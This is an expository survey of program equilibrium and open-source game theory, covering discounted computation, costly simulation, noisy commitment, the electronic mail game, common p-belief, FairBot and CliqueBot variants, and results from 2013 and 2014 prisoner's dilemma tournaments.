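*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reduces a player's payoff gradually as its program runs, instead of setting a hard deadline after which an answer is worth nothing. It multiplies the payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A program that never halts earns 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a billion steps reduce the payoff by 0.1%.

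Payoffs in this model must not be negative, or players could reduce their losses by waiting. Adding 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma used here solves this and gives Fortnow's example.

Fortnow proves a folk theorem for two-player games in which payoffs are discounted for computation time. Each program checks whether its opponent has the agreed form, and if so plays the agreed action. Otherwise it runs the opponent until it finishes, however long that takes, and plays the action that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. Suppose each player can do better than the payoff this threat would leave them. Then, for a discount factor δ close enough to 1, equilibrium payoffs come as close as desired to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least that much.

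A program gains nothing by stalling, because it earns 0 if it never halts. The program waiting for it also earns 0, which is what a program gets after the adjustment when it cooperates and the other defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can avoid the wait by defecting as soon as it finds a mismatch, since defection is the harshest reply to either action.

Fortnow's players can also coordinate random choices without the public list of random numbers that Cooper and colleagues need. Each player writes a random string of bits into its program, and both programs combine the two strings bit by bit to select a pair of actions. If either string is uniformly random, the combination is too, so neither player can bias the choice.

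Discounting eliminates some equilibria. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player can get its maximum payoff of 1 by choosing a particular action immediately. That player won't take even one extra step to read the opponent, so an outcome that depended on the reading is no longer an equilibrium.

The ε-grounded FairBot has this weakness too. Suppose each simulation lowers its player's payoff by s, including the nested ones, since they all run on that player's machine. Two FairBots then earn 2 − s(1 − ε)/ε each on average. A player who switches to CooperateBot still earns 2 and runs no simulations, so two FairBots are not in exact equilibrium for any positive s. If s is 0.001, switching raises the player's payoff by 0.009 at ε = 0.1 and by 0.099 at ε = 0.01.

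CliqueBot prevents this saving, because a program that skips the comparison has different text and CliqueBot defects against it. Two CliqueBots therefore remain in equilibrium as long as the comparison reduces each player's payoff by less than 2. FairBot responds only to behaviour, so it tolerates stray spaces but can't make its opponent read its code.

The cost of simulation, s, also affects the choice of ε. If half of FairBot's opponents are copies and half are DefectBots, the best ε is close to √s, or about 3% when s is 0.001. With a smaller ε, FairBot would lose less to DefectBots, but the extra simulation needed against copies would outweigh that gain.

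### Equilibrium when computation is costly

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives a general theory of games in which players choose machines, and payoffs depend on the actions and on how much time, memory or randomness the machines use. In one example, a player receives $2 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and can take $1 for declining. In standard game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces the payoff, declining is better when the number is long enough.

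A game can have no equilibrium if computation reduces the players' payoffs. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors for 1 point, and using a machine that randomises reduces a player's payoff by 1 point more than using one that doesn't. A randising player could avoid that extra loss by always playing whatever beats the opponent's most likely action, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them can gain by changing. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players can randomise over a finite set of machines without reducing their payoffs, and the game's payoffs and probabilities are computable.

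Costs can also make cooperation possible. When players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version, the final defection gains 2 points, discounted by a factor δ for each of the N rounds. If δ is above one half, the game lasts more than two rounds, and memory costs at least 2δᴺ, then counting isn't worthwhile and two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium. With 50 rounds and δ = 0.9, a memory cost of about 0.01 is enough.

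A cost of switching programs could similarly keep two FairBots in equilibrium, since each player would save only 0.009 by switching to CooperateBot. Halpern and Pass defend approximate equilibria on these grounds but acknowledge that a high enough switching cost can make any computable strategies an equilibrium. A designer who relies on this argument therefore needs to know the actual cost of switching.

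### Paying to see the other player's action

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, one player can simulate the other at a cost. The player who simulates learns exactly what the other will do and plays the best response. The other player doesn't find out whether they were simulated.

In the main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would usually defect, so Alice refuses.

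Now suppose Alice can simulate the system for $7,000. She can't always simulate in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the fee. Nor can she always trust Bobble blindly, because it would defect. Both must randomise:

- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected. She is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly if Bobble defects with probability 7,000/100,000, or 7%.
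- Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 for certain. Defecting earns it $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is indifferent if she trusts blindly one time in six.

Alice therefore simulates five times in six, whatever the price.

| Price | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 83% | 2% | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
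| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Each $1,000 off the price is worth $1,250 to Alice, because she also benefits from Bobble defecting less. If the price is above $20,000, she never simulates. At every price there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice refuses to deal with it.

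More generally, in any finite two-player game, the equilibria change abruptly at only finitely many prices. Between two such prices, the buyer can keep the same strategy while the seller's changes in proportion to the price. The main positive theorem covers games like Alice's, where both players would be better off if the seller could commit to an action in advance. In these games, if no tie between the buyer's best replies matters to the seller, a low enough price creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

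Outside such games, simulation can hurt either player or both. In a zero-sum game, only the buyer can gain. In another example, two players would settle on payoffs of 2 for the buyer and 1 for the seller, but free simulation lets the seller commit to a different action, and the payoffs become 1 for the buyer and 2 for the seller. The buyer does worse even though simulation is optional. In a third example, two partners would share the profits of a business, and one would keep its share behind a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business.

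Deciding whether simulation can help both players is computationally hard in general. But when the cost of simulation is low and the payoffs have no coincidental ties, finding all the equilibria takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

None of this helps in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The agent deciding whether to simulate the other program is belief-driven, and defecting is its best reply to whatever the simulation shows, so it has no reason to run one. Only a committed program such as FairBot would reward cooperation.

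### When the random draw stays hidden

Alice's purchase reveals Bobble's exact action, but Kovařík and colleagues study simulation that reveals only the probability of each action. This kind of simulation has no benefit in their simplest loan example, because Bob can keep making his robot less likely to share the profit. They prove that the same is true in every finite two-player game where the simulated player sees the other's action before choosing its own, provided that the two players would never both want to change its reply.

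Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has the option of trusting Bob partially. A safer arrangement exposes only $25,000 of her money to theft instead of $100,000, but halves what each of them gains if the robot shares, to $10,000. Alice prefers this arrangement if the robot's chance of sharing falls below about 88%, so Bob has a reason to keep it from going lower. At 88%, she still expects to gain about $5,900, which leaves room for a simulation fee.

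With a fee of $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob uses the 88% robot 92% of the time and otherwise uses one that always steals. Alice simulates the robot 31% of the time, trusting it fully if it is the 88% robot and refusing otherwise. The rest of the time, she chooses the safer arrangement without simulating. Alice earns about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200. Without simulation, both would earn nothing.

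Bob has to vary his choice of robot for this to work. If Alice knew which robot he would use, she would already know its probabilities and gain nothing by paying to learn them. For the same reason, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when this kind of simulation becomes available, including the one in which Alice refuses to lend.

Hiding a program's random draw from a simulator can also be an advantage. A partner can protect the business's profits with a randomly generated password, because a simulation that shows only probabilities doesn't reveal which password the program will draw. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which simulation benefits both players only if it can't predict the random draw.

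## Allow for doubt about whether the code is seen

So far, both players have known how well each program can see the other, even when the view was poor or expensive. But a player may be unsure whether the other program has read their code, or whether the other player knows that it has. Two well-known results in game theory suggest that even slight doubts of this kind can eliminate the benefit of being seen. Both concern agents that act on their beliefs, but committed programs can sometimes avoid the problem.

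### A commitment seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined what happens when a player moves first to influence a rival, but the rival may misread the move. The standard example is a market in which one firm, the leader, sets its output before the other, the follower. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use these payoffs, with the leader's first:

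| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high output** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader: normal output** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The leader earns 1 less from high output than from normal output, whatever the follower does. If the firms chose at the same time, both would choose normal output and earn 1. But if the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader does better with high output, because the follower's best reply is low output and the leader then earns 2.

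Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice with probability η. Could there still be an equilibrium in which the leader always chooses high output?

1. In such an equilibrium, the follower expects high output before it looks.
2. If it reads "normal", it concludes that it has misread, and chooses low output anyway.
3. The follower therefore chooses low output whatever it reads.
4. The leader can then switch to normal output and earn 3 instead of 2.

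There is no such equilibrium, however small η is. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to choose normal output, and the leader earns 1, so even slight noise removes the value of the commitment. The fruit traders who blamed every bad delivery on spoilage reasoned in the same way.

### Recovering the commitment by randomising

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. If the leader sometimes chooses normal output, a reading of "normal" might be correct, so the follower has a reason to respond to it.

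In the example, the leader chooses high output with probability 1 − η. A reading of "normal" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, since (1 − η)η = η(1 − η). This leaves the follower indifferent, and it chooses low output after that reading with probability (1 − 4η)/(2 − 4η), which leaves the leader indifferent too. At η = 0.01, the game has three equilibria:

| Leader chooses high output | Follower chooses low output after reading "high" | Follower chooses low output after reading "normal" | Leader earns |
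|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | never | 1 |
| 1% of the time | 51% | never | 1.01 |
| 99% of the time | always | 49% | 1.99 |

In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computed the equilibria for Bagwell's original payoffs, which create the same incentives. The equilibrium with strong commitment exists when readings are right at least 75% of the time.

It is less clear whether players would reach the equilibrium with strong commitment. According to Oechssler and Schlag, van Damme and Hurkens argued for it from a general theory of how players select among equilibria. Oechssler and Schlag studied populations that learn or imitate, and found that most of their processes can settle on normal output for both firms. When players change strategies one by one and occasionally experiment, a population larger than 1/η, where η is the error rate, settles on normal output in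 the long run. At an error rate of 1%, that means more than 100 players. Only a process in which everyone moves steadily towards the best reply to the whole population always leads to strong commitment.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the positive result to games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome possible under perfect observation remains approximately possible when the noise is small. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* shows that this result fails in a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

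### When a reader can't dismiss what it reads

Bagwell's argument requires that every reading be possible whatever the leader chooses. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) restates this condition and shows that the leader regains its advantage when the error in reading its output stays within narrow enough limits. Some readings are then possible only if the leader has changed its output, so the follower can't dismiss them as noise.

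The same is true in the two-output example if the follower never mistakes high output for normal output. Suppose it detects normal output with probability d. If the leader chooses normal output, it earns 3 when the follower misses this and 1 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2d. High output earns 2, so the commitment holds without randomisation if d is at least one half. A follower that misses half of all deviations but raises no false alarms therefore supports the commitment, while one that identifies each output correctly 99.9% of the time does not.

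Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph that commitment also returns if players sometimes fail to carry out their own strategies. In the example, if the leader slips into normal output more often than the follower misreads, a reading of "normal" is more likely to come from a slip than a misreading. The follower therefore responds to the reading, and the leader has a reason to aim for high output as long as η is at most a quarter.

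Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a leader that chooses its action at random, with publicly known probabilities, and a follower that sees a noisy reading of the chosen action. The follower can learn something from the reading about which action was chosen, beyond what it knows from the probabilities. In one example, the follower's payoff falls from 2 towards 0.22 as the noise grows from almost nothing until the reading is useless.

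### The electronic mail game

In Bagwell's example, the follower knows it will get a reading. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) considered players who are unsure whether their messages have arrived.

Two players face either game a or game b, and b is the less likely. Each chooses A or B.

- If both choose the action that fits the game (A in a, B in b), each earns 1.
- If both choose the other action, each earns 0.
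- If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 2 and the other earns 0.

Only player 1 learns which game is being played. If it is b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability η, and the exchange ends when one is lost. At η = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

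After even one confirmation, both players know that the game is b, so it seems they should choose B and earn 1 each. But suppose player 1 chooses A in game a, where A is never worse than B.

1. If player 2's computer has received nothing, either the game is a or the first message went missing. The game is much more likely to be a, so player 2 chooses A.
2. Suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing, which has probability η, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − η)η. The chance that the message went missing is therefore 1/(2 − η), slightly more than one half. In that case player 2 chooses A. Choosing B would lose 2 more than half the time and gain 1 at most the rest of the time, so player 1 chooses A.
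3. Suppose player 2's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The confirmation probably went missing, which would leave player 1 in the position described in step 2, choosing A. Player 2 therefore chooses A.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. The last message a player's computer sent is always slightly more likely to have been lost than to have arrived, and if it was lost, the other player has received one fewer message and chooses A. Both players therefore choose A even after a thousand confirmations, and in game b they earn 0.

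The result depends on the payoffs. If the players gained 2 by choosing B together and lost only 1 by choosing it alone, player 1 would choose B after sending a single message, provided η is below one half. The induction would stop at step 2, and the players would coordinate whenever the first message arrived.

Whether coordination fails also depends on how the messages are sent. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players instead of one informing the other. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message, and each message is lost independently with probability η. A player who receives a message knows the other probably did too. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, choosing B is worthwhile if (1 − η) − 2η ≥ 0, or η ≤ 1/3. At η = 0.01, both choose B in 98% of the cases where the game is b, though neither ever gets a confirmation. Other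 changes matter less. According to *Faulty Communication*, the failure persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and perhaps also when players decide for themselves whether to send messages.

### How nearly certain is certain enough

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Faulty messages never produce common knowledge, but coordination is still possible with the mediator's messages, though not with the confirmations. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

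An event is *common p-belief* if both players give it probability at least p, both give probability at least p to the event that both do so, and so on. We can check this without going through an infinite list by using *p-evident* events, which are events that both players give probability at least p whenever they occur. An event E is common p-belief if some p-evident event F has occurred and both players give E probability at least p whenever F occurs.

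With the mediator, "both players have received a message" is such an event. Whenever it occurs, each player gives it probability 1 − η and is certain that the game is b. If η = 0.01, it is therefore common 0.99-belief that the game is b.

In the electronic mail game, no event of this kind exists for any p of one half or more. Suppose the event were that both computers had sent at least a given number of messages. A player whose computer had sent exactly that number would think it more likely than not that its last message was lost and that the other computer had sent fewer.

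*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) sets out the main theorem. Suppose a game has an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing action. If the game's payoffs are almost certain to be common p-belief, for p close enough to 1, there is still an equilibrium in which the players almost always take those actions. In game b, B is the better choice if the other player chooses it with probability at least 2/3, so common 2/3-belief is enough. This gives the same limit of one third on the mediator's error rate.

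Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that extra information can reduce common p-belief. If two players know only that an event has probability 0.99, the event is common 0.99-belief. Splitting extra information between them, in a pattern much like the chain of confirmations, can stop the event from being common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

Morris also warns against replacing common p-belief with the similar-sounding *iterated p-belief*. An event is iterated p-belief if player 1 gives it probability at least p, gives probability at least p to player 2 doing so, and so on back and forth, and the same holds starting from player 2. This is weaker than common p-belief because a player can think two things are each likely without thinking it likely that both are true. In one of Morris's examples, player 2 gives an event probability 2/3, and gives the same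 probability to player 1 believing that player 2 believes it, but gives only 1/3 to both being true. Morris constructs cases in which an event is nearly always iterated p-belief for p close to 1 but never common p-belief for any p noticeably above one half. Long chains of "I know that you know" are therefore a poor guide to whether players will coordinate.

### Programs that may be unable to read each other

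Return to the prisoner's dilemma used here. Suppose each program has an independent probability v of being able to read the other's code, and always knows whether it has succeeded. Both players submit a CliqueBot that cooperates if it can read the opponent and finds an identical program, and defects otherwise. Each program cooperates with probability v, so each player earns

3v − v = 2v.

A player who submits any other program never receives cooperation and earns at most 0. The two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium at every v, and their loss, 2(1 − v), approaches 0 as v approaches 1. They earn 1.98 each at v = 0.99 and 0.20 each at v = 0.1.

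In this equilibrium, the players learn nothing new from reading each other's code, because each already knows that the other has submitted CliqueBot. Bagwell's follower is in the same position and ignores its reading. A belief-driven agent in the prisoner's dilemma would also ignore its reading and defect, even if it could read perfectly. CliqueBot acts on its reading because its code requires it to.

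The designers could still try to remove that requirement before play. If Bagwell's follower submitted a program that obeys the reading, it would earn 1 − η against high output, whereas a program that always chose low output would earn 1, and the leader would never see the change. Removing the check from CliqueBot changes its text, so the other program defects whenever it can read the change. The cases differ because CliqueBot's commitment to act on the reading is in code that the other program can see. This gives designers a reason to keep the commitment even when the programs can read each other only one time in ten. Without such visible code or randomisation, even readings that are right 99.9% of the time don't sustain the leader's commitment.

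A player is in more danger when the two programs differ in how well they can read each other than when both read poorly. Let v₁ be the probability that player 1's program can read player 2's, and v₂ the reverse. Player 1 earns 3v₂ − v₁ on average, which is negative if v₂ is less than a third of v₁. If player 1's program can read the other 90% of the time but the other can read it only 20% of the time, player 1 earns −0.30 and would do better with DefectBot. A player needs to believe that their program is at least a third as readable as the opponent's, but doesn't need to know exactly how readable it is.

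### The price of extra confirmations

If the programs may not be equally able to read each other, a designer could have the program cooperate only when both have read each other. If a reliable device signals to both programs that this has happened, two such programs cooperate with probability v₁v₂ and each get an expected payoff of 2v₁v₂. In the example, this one confirmation raises player 1's expected payoff from −0.30 to 0.36.

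When two programs are equally likely to see each other's code, requiring confirmations only reduces cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates only if it receives the other's code and n − 1 confirmations. If each of these n messages arrives with probability v, two copies of the program earn 2vⁿ each. At v = 0.99, they earn 1.98 if the code alone is enough, 1.81 if the program also needs nine confirmations, and 0.73 if it needs 99. A player who deviates earns at most 0 even without confirmations, so requiring them doesn't improve incentives.

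A visible commitment also solves the electronic mail game. Suppose player 1 submits a program that chooses B in game b whether or not any confirmation arrives, and the first message carries its code. Player 2 can be belief-driven. If the message arrives, player 2 sees that player 1 will choose B and does the same. If it goes missing, player 2 chooses A and player 1 loses 2. In game b, player 1 therefore earns

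(1 − η) − 2η = 1 − 3η

on average, or 0.97 at η = 0.01. Without the commitment, player 1 would choose A after getting no confirmation, and the induction would start again.

If player 1's program instead waits for k confirmations, player 2 can't be sure the last one arrived, and player 1's average payoff falls to (1 − η)²ᵏ(1 − 3η). At η = 0.01, that is 0.95 for one confirmation and 0.79 for ten, so player 1 does best by committing to require none. This assumes that a message either arrives intact or not at all. If the code could arrive altered, player 2 might dismiss an unexpected program as a copying error, as Bagwell's follower would.

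### A program that knows when nobody has read it

Some programs may be able to find out whether the opponent has read them, for example from a log of who has opened the file. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates only if it can read the opponent and the opponent has read it. Whether this raises player 1's payoff depends on what player 2's program checks. The table gives player 1's payoff at v = 0.9, where two programs that don't use the log earn 1.80 each. In every row, player 2's program defects if it can't read player 1's.

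| What player 2's program requires | Does it cooperate after reading? | Player 1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Text identical to its own | no | at most 0 |
| A proof that the opponent cooperates whenever it can read | no | at most 0 |
| A proof that the opponent cooperates when both can read | yes | 1.89 |
| One simulation in which the log shows a reader | yes | 1.89 |
| Two simulations, one with each possible log entry | no | at most 0 |

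Player 1 gains v(1 − v), the payoff it would lose by cooperating when nobody has read its program. Player 2 then earns 1.53. If both players use such programs, they cooperate only when both can read, and each earns 2v² = 1.62. For v close to 1, the loss from unreadability is therefore about twice as large, but the guarantee still weakens only gradually as v falls.

The successful deviation resembles a problem that Duclaux and colleagues warn about, in which programs recognise black-box tests. A designer can prevent the deviation by requiring programs to behave well even when their code is not read, or by not letting them see the log.

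The gain from exploitation is a more serious problem if programs cooperate by default when they can't read the opponent. Two CliqueBots with this default always cooperate with each other and earn 2 each. DefectBot earns 3(1 − v) against them, so they are in equilibrium if v is at least 1/3. But a program that requires only a proof that the opponent cooperates when both can read can be exploited at any v below 1. An opponent that cooperates when it is read and defects otherwise earns 2v + 3(1 − v) = 3 − v.

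### Belief-driven agents who do cooperate

Translucent players, whose change of mind may show before the other player has acted, reason much like the CliqueBots that cooperate by default. Capraro and Halpern's condition was αβ ≥ 1/3, where α is the chance that the other player notices a switch and β is the chance that it would otherwise cooperate. If β is 1, the condition becomes α ≥ 1/3, which is the same as the CliqueBots' limit on v.

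A player who notices the switch defects because defection is the best reply, so the punishment doesn't need a committed program to enforce it. The player also has to notice in time, because reading an action that is already final would give neither player a reason to cooperate.

Halpern and Pass contrast their approach with program equilibrium, which assumes that all players know one another's programs. In their approach, players need only beliefs about what would happen if they changed their own strategy. Suppose every player is rational given these beliefs, each believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. The first step of elimination then rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can earn 2 and defecting can earn 0, so cooperation survives.

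Halpern and Pass considered modelling leaks explicitly, as moves in a longer game. Players would then have to respond to leaks, to leaked responses, and to suspected changes of plan that never leaked, with no natural place to stop. Their model replaces this sequence with each player's belief about where it would end, so it doesn't show whether real leaks would produce the reactions players expect.

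The beliefs can also be wrong. Capraro and Halpern say that it "does not matter" what the other player would do, because the first player's choice depends only on what that player expects. In the experiments they set out to explain, players were anonymous and interacted only by computer, so no one could see a guilty expression. People may carry over expectations from everyday life, and Capraro and Halpern cite other experiments which found that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies.

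Players who cooperate only because of such an overestimate would defect if they learned that α was 0.1. Two CliqueBots that defect when they can't read each other would still be in equilibrium at that value of α.

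## Test against differently written opponents as well as noise

Two CliqueBots remain in equilibrium even if they can read each other only one time in ten, but one extra space in either program makes both defect every time. Each program reads the other correctly and finds that the texts differ. A program can therefore tolerate reading errors without tolerating differently written opponents.

### How the programs compare

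The table gives each player's payoff in two tests. In the first, the players submit differently worded versions of the same design, and every reading is correct. In the second, they submit exact copies, and each reading or simulation has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Program | Reworded copy, no errors | Exact copy, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 0, because any change to the text counts as a mismatch | 1.98, because each decision depends on one reading |
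| Similarity threshold | Up to 2, depending on how large a difference the measure assigns to the rewording | 2 if errors in the measured difference are uniform and about 1.91 if they are normal, because the threshold allows for them |
| Proof-based FairBot | 2, if a proof that the opponent cooperates fits within its limit | 1.98, if it looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates when it reads correctly |
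| ε-grounded FairBot | 2, because it runs the code and ignores the wording | 1.85 at ε = 0.1 and 1.34 at ε = 0.01, because errors pass up the chain |
| Forgiving variant | 2, for the same reason | 1.99, because an error has less effect at each level |

CliqueBot does worst in the first test but beats the ε-grounded FairBot in the second, so a designer who ran only one test could choose the wrong program. The forgiving variant looks best partly because the table leaves out DefectBot, which does equally well against that variant.

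A program can also combine two methods. Filan suggests one that cooperates if the texts match and otherwise acts as an ε-grounded FairBot, but doubts that it gains much, since the other player may have added some spaces, so that the texts no longer match. The combination does help against misreading. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the comparison and each simulation are wrong 1% of the time. Two exact copies then cooperate 99.99% of the time, because they simulate only after a failed comparison. Two ε-grounded FairBots that don't compare texts cooperate 67% of the time. Two reworded copies of the combined program usually have to simulate, and cooperate about 75% of the time.

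The comparison also restores the exact equilibrium that ordinary FairBots lose when they misread each other. Two exact copies earn almost 2.00 each. A player who switched to CooperateBot would earn 1.97, and one who switched to DefectBot would earn 0.09.

### When one program proves and the other simulates

Players who work independently may choose different methods. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the main alternatives to CliqueBot cooperate with one another. For example, a proof-based FairBot and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperate when they meet.

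1. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-based program cooperates, because that is its rule.
2. If the proof-based program cooperates, so does the simulating program. It either cooperates outright or copies the cooperation it sees.
3. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The proof-based program finds it and cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

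The formal system can treat the simulating program's random bits as an input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when its first three bits are all zero, and the proof only has to cover that case and the case where at least one of them is 1.

A variant of the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Step 2 is already that proof, so the variant doesn't need Löb's theorem here.

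PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise, PrudentBot defects and earns 3ε, while the ε-grounded FairBot earns −ε. The forgiving variant that earns 1.99 cooperates with DefectBot about 66% of the time, so PrudentBot would accept it only if θ were about a third or less.

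Oesterheld shows that any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of them.

The proof assumes accurate simulations. If the simulating program sometimes misreads its opponent, no valid proof can show that it always cooperates, so a proof-based FairBot defects if it requires such a proof. If FairBot requires only a proof that the simulating program cooperates when it reads correctly, the pair does better than two simulating programs, because the proof-based program runs no simulations and an error can occur in only one place. With ε and the error rate both at 0.01, the proof-based program always cooperates and earns 1.97, while the simulating program cooperates 99% of the time and earns 2.01. Two ε-grounded FairBots earn 1.34 each.

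### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

All of these programs except PrudentBot cooperate with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Whether that is a fault depends on where CooperateBots come from. Oesterheld argued for cooperating because an apparent CooperateBot might be part of another player's strategy. Filan objects that most things in the world are not strategists. Someone who applied this reasoning to a water bottle would have to consider what else the bottle might have done. Oesterheld replies that the person has to judge whether anybody is simulating their behaviour towards the bottle and will act on the result.

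Other programs may also punish a program for exploiting CooperateBots. TitForTatBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBots gains 1 point from each of them but loses 2 points with each TitForTatBot, because mutual cooperation becomes mutual defection. Exploitation therefore raises its total score only if there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as TitForTatBots.

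A program that tries to identify CooperateBots can also make mistakes. It can run its opponent against DefectBot to see whether the opponent still cooperates, but an opponent that recognises DefectBot can defect in the test and do something else in the real encounter. In a 2013 tournament, an entrant called HonoreDB disguised the DefectBot in its test. HonoreDB's program still cooperated with selbram's entry, which defected against everyone. HonoreDB guessed that selbram's program checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own code exactly, and selbram confirmed this. A simulated test program often fails that check even if its instructions are well disguised.

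### Probes for "nice" programs

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid long chains of simulations by testing for a general property. It calls a program *nice* if it does not try to exploit an opponent it predicts will cooperate. A program that cooperates only with nice opponents would itself be nice, so two such programs should recognise each other as nice without nested simulation.

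The post's first probe, like TitForTatBot, runs the opponent against CooperateBot. An opponent can defeat this probe by running the program it faces on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input, so it still returns "cooperate", and the opponent cooperates too. The probing program tries to run its input, which causes an error, and the error triggers the opponent to defect. The opponent then earns 3 and the probing program earns −1. According to the post, an opponent can always distinguish a test against a naive program from the real encounter, so repairing this particular probe wouldn't help.

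The second probe is the inspector that fails against BudgetBot. In its simplest form, it edits every simulation in the opponent's code to return "cooperate". Suppose the opponent cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. The edit makes the inspector appear to pass that test, so the inspector classifies the opponent as nice and cooperates. In the real encounter, the opponent's simulation shows the inspector defecting against DefectBot, so the opponent defects.

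The inspector can avoid this by replacing only simulations in which the opponent runs the inspector against the opponent's own code. But then the rules must stop programs from copying the inspector under another name, because the edit would miss simulations that run the copy.

Even with these repairs, two inspectors defect against each other. Neither simulates its opponent, so the edit changes nothing, and each still can't analyse the other's code. The inspector could treat an opponent's inspection as another call that returns "cooperate", but a hostile program could then rewrite the inspector's code to "always defect" and inspect that version, and the inspector would treat this call as returning "cooperate" too. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the opponent with FairBot's own code as the input.

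### Two tournaments

In the 2013 tournament, 21 programs written in Scheme received each other's source code, and each pair played the prisoner's dilemma once. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this as evidence that code analysis failed badly.

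The ranking depended partly on luck. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the original winner came third on average.

| Entry | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 |

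The new leaders weren't examples of successful cooperation either. Quinn's program cooperated only with the CooperateBots, in an attempt to deceive programs that used TitForTatBot's test. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's action, but the extra check on whether the opponent could reproduce its own code made it defect in every game of the original tournament.

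The entrants' comments suggest several reasons why more ambitious programs did badly. Almost a fifth of the entries acted at random, and simulating such a program once reveals little about its next action. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that used a common Scheme instruction. The last-placed entry searched its opponent's code for particular words, and cooperated with selbram's program because it contained the word "quine". Some entrants had put most of their effort into deceiving other complex programs, and gave up easy points against simple ones.

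A second tournament, in 2014, made opponents easier to read. Eleven programs played 100 rounds against each opponent and could simulate it from any history they chose, but couldn't see its source code. After each stage, the organiser eliminated the lower-scoring half. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times, and in 963 runs the same three programs reached the final and tied. All three simulated their opponents to see whether they would punish a defection, and generally cooperated with those that would. An entry with almost 500 lines of code for classifying opponents never survived the first stage.

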